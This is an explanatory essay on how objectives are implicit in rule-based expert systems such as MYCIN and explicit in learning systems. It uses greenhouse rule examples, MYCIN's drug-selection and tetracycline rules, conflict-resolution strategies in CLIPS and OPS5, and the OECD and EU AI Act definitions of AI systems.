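# Implicit goals in rule-based systems and explicit objectives in learning systems

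## Expert systems, objective functions and the difference between explicit and implicit objectives

An expert system is a computer program that applies if-then rules, drawn from human experts, to the facts of a case. Researchers at Stanford built two of the best-known ones, DENDRAL and MYCIN, in the 1960s and 1970s. DENDRAL worked out the structure of organic molecules, and MYCIN advised doctors on bacterial infections. The if-then form is far older. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter from the MYCIN team's book on the project, cites Babylonian tablets from about 650 BC that use it to pair symptoms with prognoses.

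Engineers build most present-day AI systems by choosing a number, such as the share of wrong answers, and running a learning procedure that adjusts the program until that number stops improving. Such a system therefore has a written objective. A classical expert system contains no such number, yet people still talk naturally about what it is for and what it is trying to do. Its objective could lie in the rules, in the procedure for choosing among them, in the intentions of the people who maintain it, or in an observer's interpretation. Adding a learning component to the rules raises a further question, because somebody then has to supply a number for it to improve.

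### How an expert system runs

Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, divide a rule-based program into rules, a data base and an interpreter. The data base, or working memory, holds the facts known so far about the case. The interpreter, which most writers on expert systems call the inference engine, finds rules that fit the facts and carries them out. It is the general-purpose part of the program, and can run rules about chemistry as easily as rules about infections.

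Take a greenhouse controller with three rules.

1. If the soil probe reads below 30 per cent and working memory does not yet contain "bed dry", add "bed dry".
2. If working memory contains "bed dry" and the valve is closed, open the valve.
3. If the forecast is for frost and the valve is closed, lock the valve for the night.

One evening the probe reads 24 per cent, the forecast is for frost and the valve is closed. The engine first matches every rule against these facts. Rules 1 and 3 fit, but Rule 2 does not, because "bed dry" is not yet in memory. Rules 1 and 3, with the facts they match, form the conflict set, which is everything that could fire at this moment. The engine then selects one member by a fixed procedure called the conflict-resolution strategy. Here the strategy is simply to take the first matching rule in the list, so the engine selects Rule 1. Finally, the engine acts by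 adding "bed dry" to memory, which completes one match-select-act cycle.

On the next cycle, Rules 2 and 3 both fit. The engine applies Rule 2 because it is listed first, and the valve opens. After that, no rule fits and the program stops. With the same facts and the same three rules, but Rule 3 listed first, the engine would have locked the valve on the first cycle and the bed would have stayed dry all night.

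Davis and King point out that this kind of engine reevaluates everything on every cycle. It keeps no separate record of its progress, so a new fact in memory can redirect it at once.

The greenhouse program chains forwards, from known facts to whatever follows from them. An engine can also chain backwards from a question, as MYCIN mostly did. To find out whether the bed is dry, for example, it looks for a rule whose conclusion would settle the question, finds Rule 1, and reads the probe. It never looks at the frost forecast, because the answer doesn't depend on it. Programmers call the question a *goal*, and the word has caused a good deal of confusion. A goal in backward chaining is something to find out, so the engine reaches it whether the bed turns out to be wet or dry, and the program favours neither result.

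The engine determines the direction of chaining, so the rules alone do not determine what a program does. Davis and King demonstrate this with a five-rule grammar. An engine that starts from a single symbol and matches the left-hand sides of the rules produces sentences of the language, while an engine that matches the right-hand sides checks whether a given string is a sentence. Inferring an objective from a set of rules therefore requires knowing which engine will run them.

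### Policy, objective function, loss and reward

A policy is the complete mapping from situations to actions that a system follows, regardless of how it is implemented. The greenhouse program's whole policy is small enough to fit in a table. The valve starts closed in each row.

| Situation | Rules in the order 1, 2, 3 | Rules in the order 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dry soil, frost forecast | Opens the valve | Locks the valve |
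| Dry soil, no frost forecast | Opens the valve | Opens the valve |
| Moist soil, frost forecast | Locks the valve | Locks the valve |
| Moist soil, no frost forecast | Leaves it closed | Leaves it closed |

Every system that acts has a policy, even a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, whose policy nobody could write out as a table. A system can have a policy without having a score, and this policy contains no score.

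An objective function is such a score: a function, written down in the system or in its training procedure, that gives each outcome or behaviour a number to be raised or lowered. The owner of the greenhouse might rate a policy π by the share of the week's 168 hours in which the probe read at least 30 per cent:

J(π) = (hours at 30 per cent or more) ÷ 168

A policy that manages 150 such hours scores about 0.89. The owner can calculate J for either column of the table, but the rule program runs without using it.

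A loss is an objective function that the training procedure tries to lower, usually a measure of error. Suppose the owner adds a component that predicts tomorrow's soil moisture from today's weather. A common loss for n predictions is the average squared error:

L = (1/n) × Σ (predicted − actual)²

If the component predicts 30 and 22 on two days and the true readings are 28 and 25, the errors are 2 and −3 and the loss L is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. Training makes small adjustments to the component's internal numbers to reduce L.

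A reward is a number that arrives step by step while a system acts, and the learner tries to raise the total over time. For hour t the owner might set

r(t) = m(t) − 0.1 × w(t)

where m is 1 if the soil is moist enough and 0 if it is not, and w is the water used in litres. A moist hour that costs three litres earns 0.7. The learner tries out different ways of running the valve and keeps to those that bring in more reward. The 0.1 deserves a second look. It fixes a rate of exchange between water and moisture, ten litres to one moist hour, which the owner of the rule program never had to state.

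### What the owner wants, what the probe records and what the program does

The owner wants healthy tomatoes. That is the designers' purpose, meaning what the people who build and run the system want it to achieve. Tomato health is hard to record every hour, so the probe reading stands in for it as a proxy measure. A third concept, the effective goal, is the ordering of outcomes that best predicts what the system does, including when circumstances change.

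On an ordinary day these three are impossible to tell apart, because the valve opens, the reading rises and the tomatoes do well. Suppose a child moves the probe to a pot of wet compost. The reading goes to 60 per cent, the valve stays shut and the tomatoes wilt. An observer who assumed the goal was "keep the reading at 30 or above" would predict this behaviour correctly, but one who assumed it was "keep the tomatoes healthy" would not. So the effective goal concerns the reading, although the owner's purpose has not changed. This shows that purpose and behaviour can differ even in a plain rule system with no learning component or objective function.

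The code of a rule-based system does not show what its designers wanted it to achieve. Davis and King describe two groups of researchers who used the same design, based on rules and memory, for different purposes. Psychologists wanted programs that reproduced human performance, including forgetting and mistakes, so they might count it as a success when a program lost an item from memory. The builders of DENDRAL and MYCIN wanted the task done without errors of any sort, so they might treat the same loss as a fault.

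### The OECD's four kinds of objective

Governments have also had to put this into words, because laws on AI must define what they regulate. The most widely borrowed definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Its 2019 version referred to systems that work towards "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the member countries changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives". In March 2024 the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum that sorts objectives into four kinds. The fuller wording is in the OECD's *What is AI?*, a blog post whose authors write in their own name.

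- Explicit and human-defined: the developer encodes the objective directly, for instance as an objective function. The examples include simple classifiers, game-playing systems, planning algorithms and reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward.
- Implicit in rules: people write down what to do in each circumstance, as in "If the traffic light is red, stop." Obeying the law or avoiding accidents may be the point of the rule, and obvious to its author, but neither appears in the system.
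- Implicit in training data: the system learns to imitate examples, as a large language model imitates human writing, and takes on whatever objectives lie behind them. The engineers may not know what those are.
- Not fully known in advance: the system learns about people's objectives as it deals with them, as when a recommender gradually narrows down a user's tastes.

The OECD accepts that these kinds can overlap. It also holds that objectives always trace back to a human who started the development process, even when the objectives are implicit. Deleting "human-defined" therefore changed less than it might seem.

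A classical expert system clearly belongs under "implicit in rules". The traffic-light example shows how little can be inferred about the goal from such a rule. A car that stops at red to obey the law and one that stops to avoid a crash behave identically until they meet a light stuck on red at an empty crossroads, and the rule is equally compatible with both goals. The rules of a game play a different role, as in the blog post's example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Those rules let Deep Blue play legal moves, but it finds good moves largely by searching through possible continuations. Production rules in an expert system pick the action, so the standard for a "good" action must already be in the rules or come from somewhere else.

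A planning algorithm, which is on the OECD's own list, has an explicit objective and need not learn anything. Language models do learn, and they have both explicit and implicit objectives. Engineers give such a model the objective to "predict the next word", as the OECD bloggers put it, but by their account nobody explicitly programs its ultimate objective, which comes in through the training data. The usual loss on each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so the loss is about 0.69 if p was 0.5 and about 0.11 if p was 0.9. This explicit formula is the same whether the training text consists of medical advice or forum quarrels, and it contains no term for being truthful or useful. What the model ends up doing for people depends on the text and on how the model generalises from it.

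The claim that rule-based systems have implicit goals and learning systems have explicit objectives is roughly right in the narrow sense that a learning component needs some explicit measure, while a set of rules can work without one. That measure may not capture what anybody wants, and the trained system may not pursue it. The distinction between explicit and implicit can also be fine. The OECD classes simple classifiers as "explicit" and language models as "implicit in training data", although both typically learn by reducing a loss on examples that people produced.

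### The European Commission's guidelines

The European Union's AI Act uses the OECD's phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" almost unchanged, which gives the wording legal consequences. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a tool that is not an "AI system" falls outside most of the Act, while a firm that engages in a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), adopted on 29 July 2025 as document C(2025) 5053, interpret the definition but are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

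The Commission describes explicit objectives as clearly stated goals that the developer encodes directly, for example as a cost function, a probability or a cumulative reward to optimise. It describes implicit objectives as unstated goals that one can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. The Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives, which it calls internal, from its intended purpose, the use the provider has in mind. Its example is a company's virtual assistant whose objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. The assistant's intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks, and meeting it also depends on things such as the instructions for use and how the assistant fits into the department's work.

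Intended purpose corresponds fairly well to designers' purpose, but "objective" is harder to place. The company wants the assistant to give accurate answers. If the assistant contains a language model, however, the training loss probably measured how well the model predicted text, as the Commission explains a few pages later. So "objective" covers both a formal measure and a standard of good performance that may appear nowhere in the code.

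Expert systems also fit awkwardly into the guidelines because their rules come from people. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that rest on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", yet the Commission names early expert systems for medical diagnosis, whose rules came entirely from people, as a prominent example of AI. The best way to reconcile the two is probably through the inference engine, since the Commission counts matching and chaining over encoded knowledge as reasoning, whereas a database filter merely carries out an instruction. This only partly resolves the problem, because elsewhere in the same document the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining what sets them apart. A lawyer could argue that the greenhouse controller is an AI system because it matches and chains, or that it is not because it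 only executes rules that a person wrote.

Whether software meets the definition evidently does not depend on how explicit its objective is. The definition covers the diagnostic expert system, which has no score for outcomes. Yet the Commission gives as an example of excluded software a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with an evaluation function, even though its objective is about as explicit as a software objective can be.

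Neither the Commission nor the OECD appears to have revised its text in 2026. When the Commission announced the first version of its guidelines in February 2025, in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, it said that it would update them as necessary. But Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a legal round-up from the summer of 2026, lists new guidance only on high-risk classification, general-purpose models and transparency. The European Union amended the Act itself in July 2026, through Regulation 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", but did not change the definition of an AI system. The regulation added an annex of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. One code, AIH 0101, covers AI systems based on "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems", so the legislators evidently assume that at least some expert systems count as AI systems. The OECD was still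 offering the 2024 text of its memorandum on its website in October 2026.

The two bodies therefore still differ on the sources of implicit objectives, which matters for rule-based programs. The OECD traces these objectives to rules as well as to training data. The Commission writes that they may arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment, and does not mention rules. This could be for brevity, since "may" allows for other sources and "underlying assumptions" is broad enough to include what a rule's author had in mind. Still, the omission leaves the early diagnostic systems in an odd position, because they count as AI and so must have objectives, but have no training data. One solution is to call their objectives explicit, because the developers of a backward-chaining program did encode a goal in it, namely the question it is meant to answer. That would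 satisfy the letter of the Commission's definition, but it would also treat finding out which organism is causing an infection as the same kind of thing as wanting the patient to recover.

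## What MYCIN's goals and rules say about its purpose

MYCIN is a good case to examine in detail because its builders described how it worked almost rule by rule and used the word "goal" throughout. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* splits the program's task into four decisions: which organisms are causing significant disease, what those organisms probably are, which drugs might work against them, and which drug or drugs are best. The first three look like questions of fact. The fourth requires a standard for what counts as best, so it is the obvious place to look for any preference about outcomes in MYCIN.

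### How Rule 092 starts a consultation

In 1975 MYCIN had 200 rules. The team called one of them, Rule 092, the goal rule. Its content is roughly this:

- If some organism requires therapy, and the program has also considered organisms that may be present without having grown in a culture,
- then list the drugs that may work and choose the best recommendation from the list.
- Otherwise, report that the patient needs no therapy.

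To run a consultation, the program creates an empty record for the patient and tries to apply Rule 092 to it. Everything the doctor sees on the screen results from that attempt.

To test the first condition, the program must determine whether any organism requires therapy. It searches for rules that could settle this and finds two. It starts with Rule 090, under which an organism requires therapy if it is associated with significant disease. No organism is on record yet, so the program prompts the doctor to enter any that are present. If the doctor enters one, the program must determine whether it is significant, and five rules address this. Under one of them, Rule 038, an organism from a normally sterile site in the body is probably significant. No rule can infer the site of the culture, so the program prompts the doctor for it. If the answer is "blood", Rule 038 applies, its conclusion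 is used in Rule 090, and the program can return to the first condition of Rule 092.

MYCIN builds its chain of goals with two procedures that call each other, MONITOR and FINDOUT. MONITOR checks the conditions of a rule one at a time. When a fact is missing, it calls FINDOUT, which gets the fact from other rules or from the doctor. To try those other rules, FINDOUT calls MONITOR again, so the chain of goals grows as the patient's case requires.

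Each missing fact becomes a backward-chaining goal. These goals are questions, because FINDOUT gathers the evidence and returns whatever value results, rather than trying to establish that a condition is true. MONITOR then compares that value with the condition.

MYCIN investigates more than a rule's condition requires. Clancey, who joined the MYCIN team in 1975, first published an analysis of this behavior in 1983. His example, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, is a rule that applies only if the infection is meningitis. To check that condition, MYCIN tries every rule that bears on what the infection is, including rules that point to other infections. A program trying to reach one particular answer would not need to collect evidence for the others.

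The "otherwise" branch of Rule 092 supports the same conclusion. If no organism needs treating, the program reports this and skips the choice of drugs, and nothing in the code marks that outcome as worse than a prescription. The top goal in the chain is called REGIMEN. Clancey describes it as a placeholder, like the name of a subroutine, although the name sounds like a purpose.

### How MYCIN chose the "best" drug

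The last step of Rule 092 is different because "best" implies that some drugs are better than others. Most MYCIN rules added a conclusion to the patient's record, but Rule 092 called ordinary program code, written in LISP, to choose the drugs.

In the original version, the code began with a list of drugs for each probable organism. The list for *Pseudomonas* contained colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin at .96 each, carbenicillin at .65 and sulfisoxazole at .64. These figures came from Stanford's microbiology laboratory and were the probabilities that a *Pseudomonas* sample from Stanford Hospital would be sensitive to each drug. The program treated figures within .05 of each other as almost identical. It also took account of whether the patient was already receiving a drug that might work, because human consultants don't usually insist on changing such a drug.

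The three leading drugs tie at .96, so MYCIN ordered them by efficacy, which the team's medical experts had ranked on a scale from 1 to 10. The ranking reflected factors such as whether a drug kills bacteria or only stops them from multiplying, and how readily it causes allergies. Gentamicin ranked above the other two, so MYCIN considered it first. The program then checked for drugs that could cover several organisms at once, and applied screening rules for allergies and other contraindications.

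The efficacy ranking is a value judgement, since somebody had to decide how much killing power makes up for a greater risk of allergy. The .05 margin is another, since it meant the experts' ranking could decide between drugs at .96 and .92 but not between drugs at .96 and .90, however large the difference in efficacy.

Such a margin can even prevent the comparisons from producing a ranking. This can happen with three hypothetical drugs, none of which the patient is receiving yet.

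| Drug | Sensitivity | Efficacy rank (10 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| A | .96 | 2 |
| B | .92 | 5 |
| C | .88 | 9 |

A and B are within .05 of each other, so B ranks above A on efficacy. For the same reason, C ranks above B. But A and C are .08 apart, so A ranks above C on sensitivity. No objective function could reproduce all three results, since it would have to score B above A, C above B and A above C. Shortliffe describes the procedure only in general terms and calls it somewhat arbitrary, so the code may have avoided this cycle, for instance by comparing each drug only with the leading one. Still, the example shows that a program can make a series of sensible choices that follow no consistent ordering.

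The revised version did have a consistent ordering. Clancey explains in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* that the team had patched the original code for one special case after another until they were losing track of how a change would affect the output. The replacement first sorts the drugs for each organism into first, second and third choices, then works through a fixed list of patterns, which begins as follows.

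| Pattern | Drugs in the combination |
|---|---|
| 1 | One first-choice drug |
| 2 | Two first-choice drugs |
| 3 | One first-choice drug and one second-choice drug |
| 4 | One first-choice drug and one third-choice drug |

For each pattern, the program proposes drug combinations and tests them. A combination must cover all the most likely organisms, must not include two drugs of the same class, and must suit the patient in respects such as age and allergies. The program recommends the first combination that passes.

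In one consultation that Clancey reproduces, the program recommended chloramphenicol, a first choice, with gentamicin, a second choice (pattern 3). When the doctor asked for an alternative without chloramphenicol, the program offered methicillin, a first choice, with gentamicin, now a third choice for some of the organisms (pattern 4). It described this combination as "substantially inferior". It could grade a doctor's own prescription in the same way.

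The list settles some conflicts between goals. A single second-choice drug is not among the first four patterns, so two first-choice drugs rank above it. The patient therefore takes an extra drug, with the added cost and risk of side effects, to get a better match to the organisms. One could number the patterns and say that the program minimises the number, which is close to an objective function and qualifies the general statement that a classical expert system contains no score. However, this score applies to prescriptions and has no term for whether the patient recovers, so even here the designers' purpose is represented only by a proxy.

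The laboratory, the doctors and the programmers all contributed to this ordering. The laboratory supplied the sensitivity figures, and the doctors supplied the considerations that mattered. But Clancey reports that the doctors had not put those considerations in order and were unsure how to resolve conflicts among them. The programmers therefore imposed a framework that did both. They had decided against a scoring formula because they wanted the program's judgements to look familiar to doctors, but a program still needs a definite order in which to try things.

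### The tetracycline rule

MYCIN's best-known value judgement is in a screening rule that, in Clancey's 1983 wording, forbids prescribing tetracycline to a patient under 8. The coded version was a little weaker because it gave "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that tetracycline was not a potential therapy for a child below the age limit.

The reason is that tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. None of this appears in the rule. Clancey fills in the missing steps:

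1. A child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to the child's developing bones.
3. The teeth become discoloured.
4. That is an undesirable change in the body.
5. So the doctor should not give the drug.

Steps 2 and 3 are facts of chemistry and physiology. Step 4 introduces a value judgement with the word "undesirable". Clancey remarks that nobody feels compelled to ask why people don't want black teeth, which may be why nobody writing a rule would think to state the judgement.

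The omission matters when following the rule would defeat its purpose. Suppose a six-year-old has an infection that may be fatal, and tetracycline is the drug most likely to cure it. A doctor who knows the reason for the rule can weigh stained teeth against the child's life and prescribe the drug. MYCIN could not make that comparison. The factor of .8 did not rule tetracycline out, since Shortliffe notes that the procedure could still recommend a mildly contraindicated drug if other considerations strongly favoured it. But the rule's only conditions were the drug's name and the patient's age, so it gave the same .8 for a child with a slight infection as for one close to death.

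Other screening rules did include a competing consideration. One reserved gentamicin for three kinds of bacteria, *Pseudomonas*, *Serratia* and *Hafnia*, unless the patient was so ill that the doctor could not risk using a different drug of the same family while waiting for laboratory results. Shortliffe describes this concern as ecological, which presumably means keeping the drug effective for later patients. Rules can express a trade-off like this one, between the patient being treated and patients in general, only if someone foresees it and writes down how to settle it.

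### Certainty factors and the order of clauses

The diagnostic part of the program also contains values, but they are harder to see there. A certainty factor is a number from −1 to +1 that an expert attaches to a rule to show how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. For example, if a meningitis patient is taking steroids, one rule assigns a certainty factor of .4 to *E. coli* as a possible cause.

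The arithmetic is simple. When the conditions are themselves uncertain, the program takes the least certain of them and multiplies it by the factor for the rule. If the three conditions of a rule stand at 1.0, .8 and .6, and the rule has a factor of .8, the conclusion gets .6 × .8 = .48. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors X and Y, the combined factor is

X + Y × (1 − X)

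Clancey found that the certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mixed probability with judgements of cost and benefit. A factor also reflected how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing therapy. The danger of a disease is an obvious reason to consider it, though Clancey does not single it out.

Two experts who agree about the medical facts, and disagree only about how much a missed diagnosis matters, can give the same MYCIN rule different certainty factors. Suppose an organism causes about one in ten of the cases a rule describes, but kills quickly without treatment. One expert gives the rule a factor of .1, to match the frequency. Another gives it .3, so that nobody overlooks the organism. If two such rules apply to the same patient, the first expert's factors combine to .1 + .1 × .9 = .19, and the second expert's to .3 + .3 × .7 = .51. When a condition in another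 rule tests whether a hypothesis holds, MYCIN treats anything at .2 or below as false, so the organism drops out of that line of reasoning with the first expert's factors but stays in with the second's.

Nobody can tell from a certainty factor alone how much of it reflects probability. A factor of .3 might describe a fairly common organism or a rare and dangerous one. The answers to MYCIN's "questions of fact" could therefore depend partly on what the experts wanted to avoid.

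The order of the clauses in a rule carries information of a different sort. One rule about alcoholism has these conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. There is only circumstantial evidence about the organism.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

Logically, the order makes no difference, because the rule applies only if all five conditions are true. But MONITOR stops at the first condition that fails. With a six-year-old patient, it stops at the age and never asks about drinking. If the last two clauses changed places, the doctor would have to answer an absurd question. The clauses about meningitis and bacteria also take the program from a general diagnosis to a more specific one, which is a strategy that doctors would recognise. Clancey points out that MYCIN contains no statement of this strategy, nor of the connection between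 age and alcoholism. (The order in which the program tries whole rules is another matter, since it mostly reflects when the team entered them.)

These choices mostly save the doctor time and annoyance. Shortliffe explains that the team put the most widely used conditions first because they screened out irrelevant rules early. The team also made the program ask certain basic questions as soon as the doctor mentioned a new organism, because doctors became annoyed if those questions came late. MYCIN could help patients only if doctors were willing to use it, so saving them time and annoyance was also part of the designers' purpose, although it appears in the program only as a list of things to ask first.

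### Whether the aim is missing from the program

Clancey's analysis suggests a more general argument about goals.

1. MYCIN's rules leave out the reasons that justify them.
2. Those reasons contain the aim of the rules.
3. Therefore, the aim is not in the program.

Clancey argued for the first step. While working on GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, he found that GUIDON could not explain why a rule was right. The other two steps go beyond what he wrote, although his point that a doctor may knowingly break the tetracycline rule comes close to the second.

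There is good evidence for the first step besides the tetracycline rule. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify. When he later reorganised the rules, he needed many hours with the people who wrote them to work out what the clauses were for. Clancey also found that doctors often could not say why a rule they followed was correct. But even if experts don't think through such reasons when they use a rule, the reasons are still missing from the program.

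The second step applies to only some rules. Clancey sorts the justifications into four kinds: identifying properties, causes, facts about the world, and definitions. For example, the rule that a gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* is justified because *Bacteroides* has those properties. Writing down this justification would add knowledge of bacteriology but not an aim.

Leaving out the reason for a rule can do harm even when that reason is purely factual. Clancey mentions an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, after freak winds had carried the organism from the San Joaquin Valley. Doctors expected such patients to have travelled to the valley. Someone who understood why travel mattered could adapt to the new situation, but a program with only the association between travel and the disease could not. It would lack knowledge of how the disease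 spreads, though the aim of the diagnosis would be the same. The missing reason includes an aim mainly where a rule recommends or forbids something, or where an expert has raised a certainty factor because a diagnosis is important.

The third step is too strong. The list of drug patterns, the efficacy ranking and the .8 against tetracycline are all in the program, and each is the result of somebody's preferences. A reader of the code could tell that its authors were reluctant to give tetracycline to children, but not why, or what would justify giving it anyway. A hospital that cared only about lawsuits over stained teeth might have written the same rule. A more defensible conclusion is that MYCIN contained the results of its authors' value judgements without the reasons needed to extend them to cases they had not foreseen.

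### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

This could be a limitation of rules in general or just of how the team built MYCIN. Two later systems help show which, because their designers tried to put back what MYCIN was missing.

The first is NEOMYCIN, a reorganised and extended version of MYCIN for use in teaching. Clancey and Letsinger (1981) separated the diagnostic strategy from the medical facts and put it in meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. One meta-rule makes the program ask a distinguishing question when two diagnoses under consideration differ in some feature, such as the disease's location or duration. They put the knowledge that children are unlikely to be alcoholics in separate screening rules. A principle about combining circumstantial and laboratory evidence had been implicit in 40 pairs of MYCIN's rules, and NEOMYCIN has rules specifically for such reasoning.

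As a result, the question about alcoholism is part of a larger plan. Alcoholism weakens a patient's defences, which makes unusual infections more likely, so the question helps to widen the range of causes under consideration. Clancey and Letsinger deliberately organised the strategy into tasks that make sense as things an expert tries to do, so a program can clearly contain aims of this kind.

But these are all aims of inquiry, such as widening the range of diagnoses or telling two of them apart. NEOMYCIN makes explicit what a diagnostician is trying to find out, but not the value judgement in the tetracycline rule. Some of the strategy also became implicit again at a higher level. Clancey acknowledges that the order of the meta-rules favoured a diagnosis's alternatives over its subtypes, and that the system did not represent this preference as a strategy. Further rules could govern the order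 of the meta-rules, but those rules would also need an order.

The second system, *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983), deals with the missing reasons more directly. Programmers need these reasons while writing the code but usually leave them out of it. In XPLAIN, an automatic programmer writes the consulting program instead. The automatic programmer refines abstract goals in steps, using a model of descriptive facts about the field and a set of principles that prescribe what to do. XPLAIN keeps the structure of these refinements and examines it to justify the finished code. Swartout used the system to rebuild major portions of a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug.

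If the tetracycline rule had been built this way, it might have started from the goal of avoiding undesirable changes in the body. The model would contain the fact that tetracycline stains developing teeth. The rule would follow from that fact and a principle of withholding a drug from any group of patients in whom it causes an undesirable change. Anyone later deciding whether to relax the rule could trace it back to the goal.

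XPLAIN is therefore strong evidence that an expert system can contain the aims behind its rules. MYCIN lacked them because of how people wrote it. A person still had to supply the goals in XPLAIN, however, and recording the goal behind the rule would not be enough to save the six-year-old with the dangerous infection. The developer would also have to include the goal of keeping the patient alive and a principle for deciding between the two goals.

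### Clancey's second thoughts

Ten years after the original article, Clancey changed his mind about what a justification is. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that in 1975 he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". He had once regarded the justification of a rule as an objective account of why it was correct. By 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, and thought people could give any number of rationales for or against a rule as circumstances changed. A good rationale would record how the previous version had fallen short in use, and producing it might involve rethinking the program's goals.

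If several rationales fit the same rule equally well, there may be no single aim to recover. This is a new problem for the argument about missing aims, which assumes that each rule has one true justification that its writers failed to record.

Clancey's point seems right about what a rule should be for, but less right about where the rule came from. Whether the doctors on the project avoided tetracycline because of its effect on teeth is a historical question, and a later rationale cannot change the answer. In XPLAIN, the refinements produced the code, so the record of them is not just one possible rationalisation among many. But neither history settles what people should use the rules for now.

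The MYCIN team had already seen a goal's meaning change in this way. As they added rules, "significant" came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a culture. In 1983 Clancey treated this as a fault that a better representation could prevent, but in 1993 he treated it as an inherent part of how representations change. GUIDON used the rules unchanged for a new purpose, teaching students how a doctor thinks. MYCIN tried every relevant rule, which was acceptable in a program meant to give good advice but a serious defect in one meant to teach.

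## Whether conflict resolution expresses a preference

The greenhouse controller opened the valve or locked it depending only on which rule came first in the list. Changing the conflict-resolution strategy can also switch the action, without any change to the list. The strategy could therefore plausibly contain a hidden objective, since it determines what happens whenever the rules allow more than one action. Whether it expresses a preference about outcomes depends on what it compares.

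### The criteria for choosing a rule

Conflict resolution strategies combine a few standard criteria to choose among instantiations. An instantiation is a rule together with the particular facts that satisfy its conditions, so one rule can appear in the conflict set several times. The engine gives each fact a time tag, a number that increases with every addition to working memory.

- Refraction removes any instantiation that has already fired. The rule can still fire on other facts, or on the same facts if they stop satisfying its conditions and later satisfy them again. Without refraction, a rule that left its own conditions true could fire forever.
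- Recency favours the instantiation with the newest facts, meaning those with the highest time tags.
- Specificity favours the rule whose conditions contain the most tests.
- Priority favours the rule to which the programmer has given the highest number. In CLIPS, a rule language that NASA developed in the 1980s, this number is the rule's *salience*.
- Order of entry favours the rule that the programmer defined first.
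- Arbitrary choice takes whichever instantiation the software happens to reach.

CLIPS applies several conflict resolution criteria in turn. According to *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, a section of its programming guide, it ranks rules by salience first. Among rules of equal salience, it uses whichever of seven strategies the developer has selected. If rules are still tied, the choice is arbitrary but not random. It depends on how the current version of CLIPS works internally, so developers should not rely on it.

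The engine measures a rule's specificity by counting its tests, not by judging how well the rule fits the case. In CLIPS, each less-than test adds a point, so a rule that requires moisture to be below 30 and also below 50 counts as more specific than a rule that only requires it to be below 30, although the two match in the same situations. The software company LispWorks uses a different count in its rule system, with points for things such as repeated variables, so which of two rules is more specific could depend on the engine.

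### LEX and MEA

OPS5, a rule language that Charles Forgy developed at Carnegie Mellon University, offers two strategies. The first, LEX (for "lexicographic"), has four steps.

1. Discard every instantiation that has already fired. If none remains, select nothing.
2. Compare the newest fact in each remaining instantiation. The higher time tag wins. If the tags are equal, compare the second-newest facts, and so on. If one instantiation runs out of facts before the other, the longer one wins.
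3. If there is still a tie, choose the rule with the most tests in its conditions.
4. If there is still a tie, choose arbitrarily.

The second strategy, MEA (for "means-ends analysis"), adds a step after the first. This step compares only the facts that match each rule's first condition and picks the rule with the newest one. If rules tie, MEA compares their remaining facts by recency, then compares their number of tests, and finally chooses arbitrarily. Programmers use the added step by making the current task the first condition of each rule, as in "the task is to check the heating". Rules for the newest task then take precedence, even when other facts are newer.

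John McDermott and Forgy had already considered what a strategy should achieve in *Production system conflict resolution strategies* (1977), which dealt with programs that keep growing and face many demands, some of them competing or unexpected. They wanted such a program to be sensitive, responding to new facts, and stable, keeping some continuity in what it is doing. Recency helps with both. The program responds to a new fact at once, and because each step of a task usually adds facts of its own, the program tends to stay with that task.

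Both requirements concern how a system runs and don't specify what result it should reach. A medical program could respond to every new symptom, finish every line of reasoning it began, and still recommend the wrong drug each time. McDermott and Forgy were looking for support that an engine could give any set of rules, so they could hardly have included a view of which results are good.

### Four rules that give four different answers

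Suppose a greenhouse program gives the grower one job for the evening and then stops. The developer entered its four rules in this order:

1. If the soil is dry, tell the grower to water the bed.
2. If the leaves have mould and the soil is dry, tell the grower to water the roots by hand.
3. If the forecast is for frost, tell the grower to light the gas heater.
4. If the gas alarm is on, tell the grower to shut off the gas.

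Each rule also requires that the grower have no job yet, so the first rule to fire disables the other three. Rule 4 has a priority of 10, and the others have a priority of 0. The same four facts are true on Monday and Tuesday, but they arrive in a different order. On both evenings, the engine selects a rule only after all four facts have arrived.

| Fact | Time tag on Monday | Time tag on Tuesday |
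|---|---|---|
| The soil is dry | 1 | 4 |
| The leaves have mould | 2 | 2 |
| The gas alarm is on | 3 | 3 |
| The forecast is for frost | 4 | 1 |

On Monday, specificity selects Rule 2, the only rule that needs two of these facts. Recency selects Rule 3, because the frost forecast came last. Priority selects Rule 4, and order of entry selects Rule 1. Each criterion therefore leads to a different job, although the rules and facts are the same.

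| Strategy | Job on Monday | Job on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Water the roots by hand | Water the roots by hand |
| Recency, as in LEX | Light the gas heater | Water the roots by hand |
| Recency, as in MEA | Light the gas heater | Water the bed |
| Priority | Shut off the gas | Shut off the gas |
| Order of entry | Water the bed | Water the bed |
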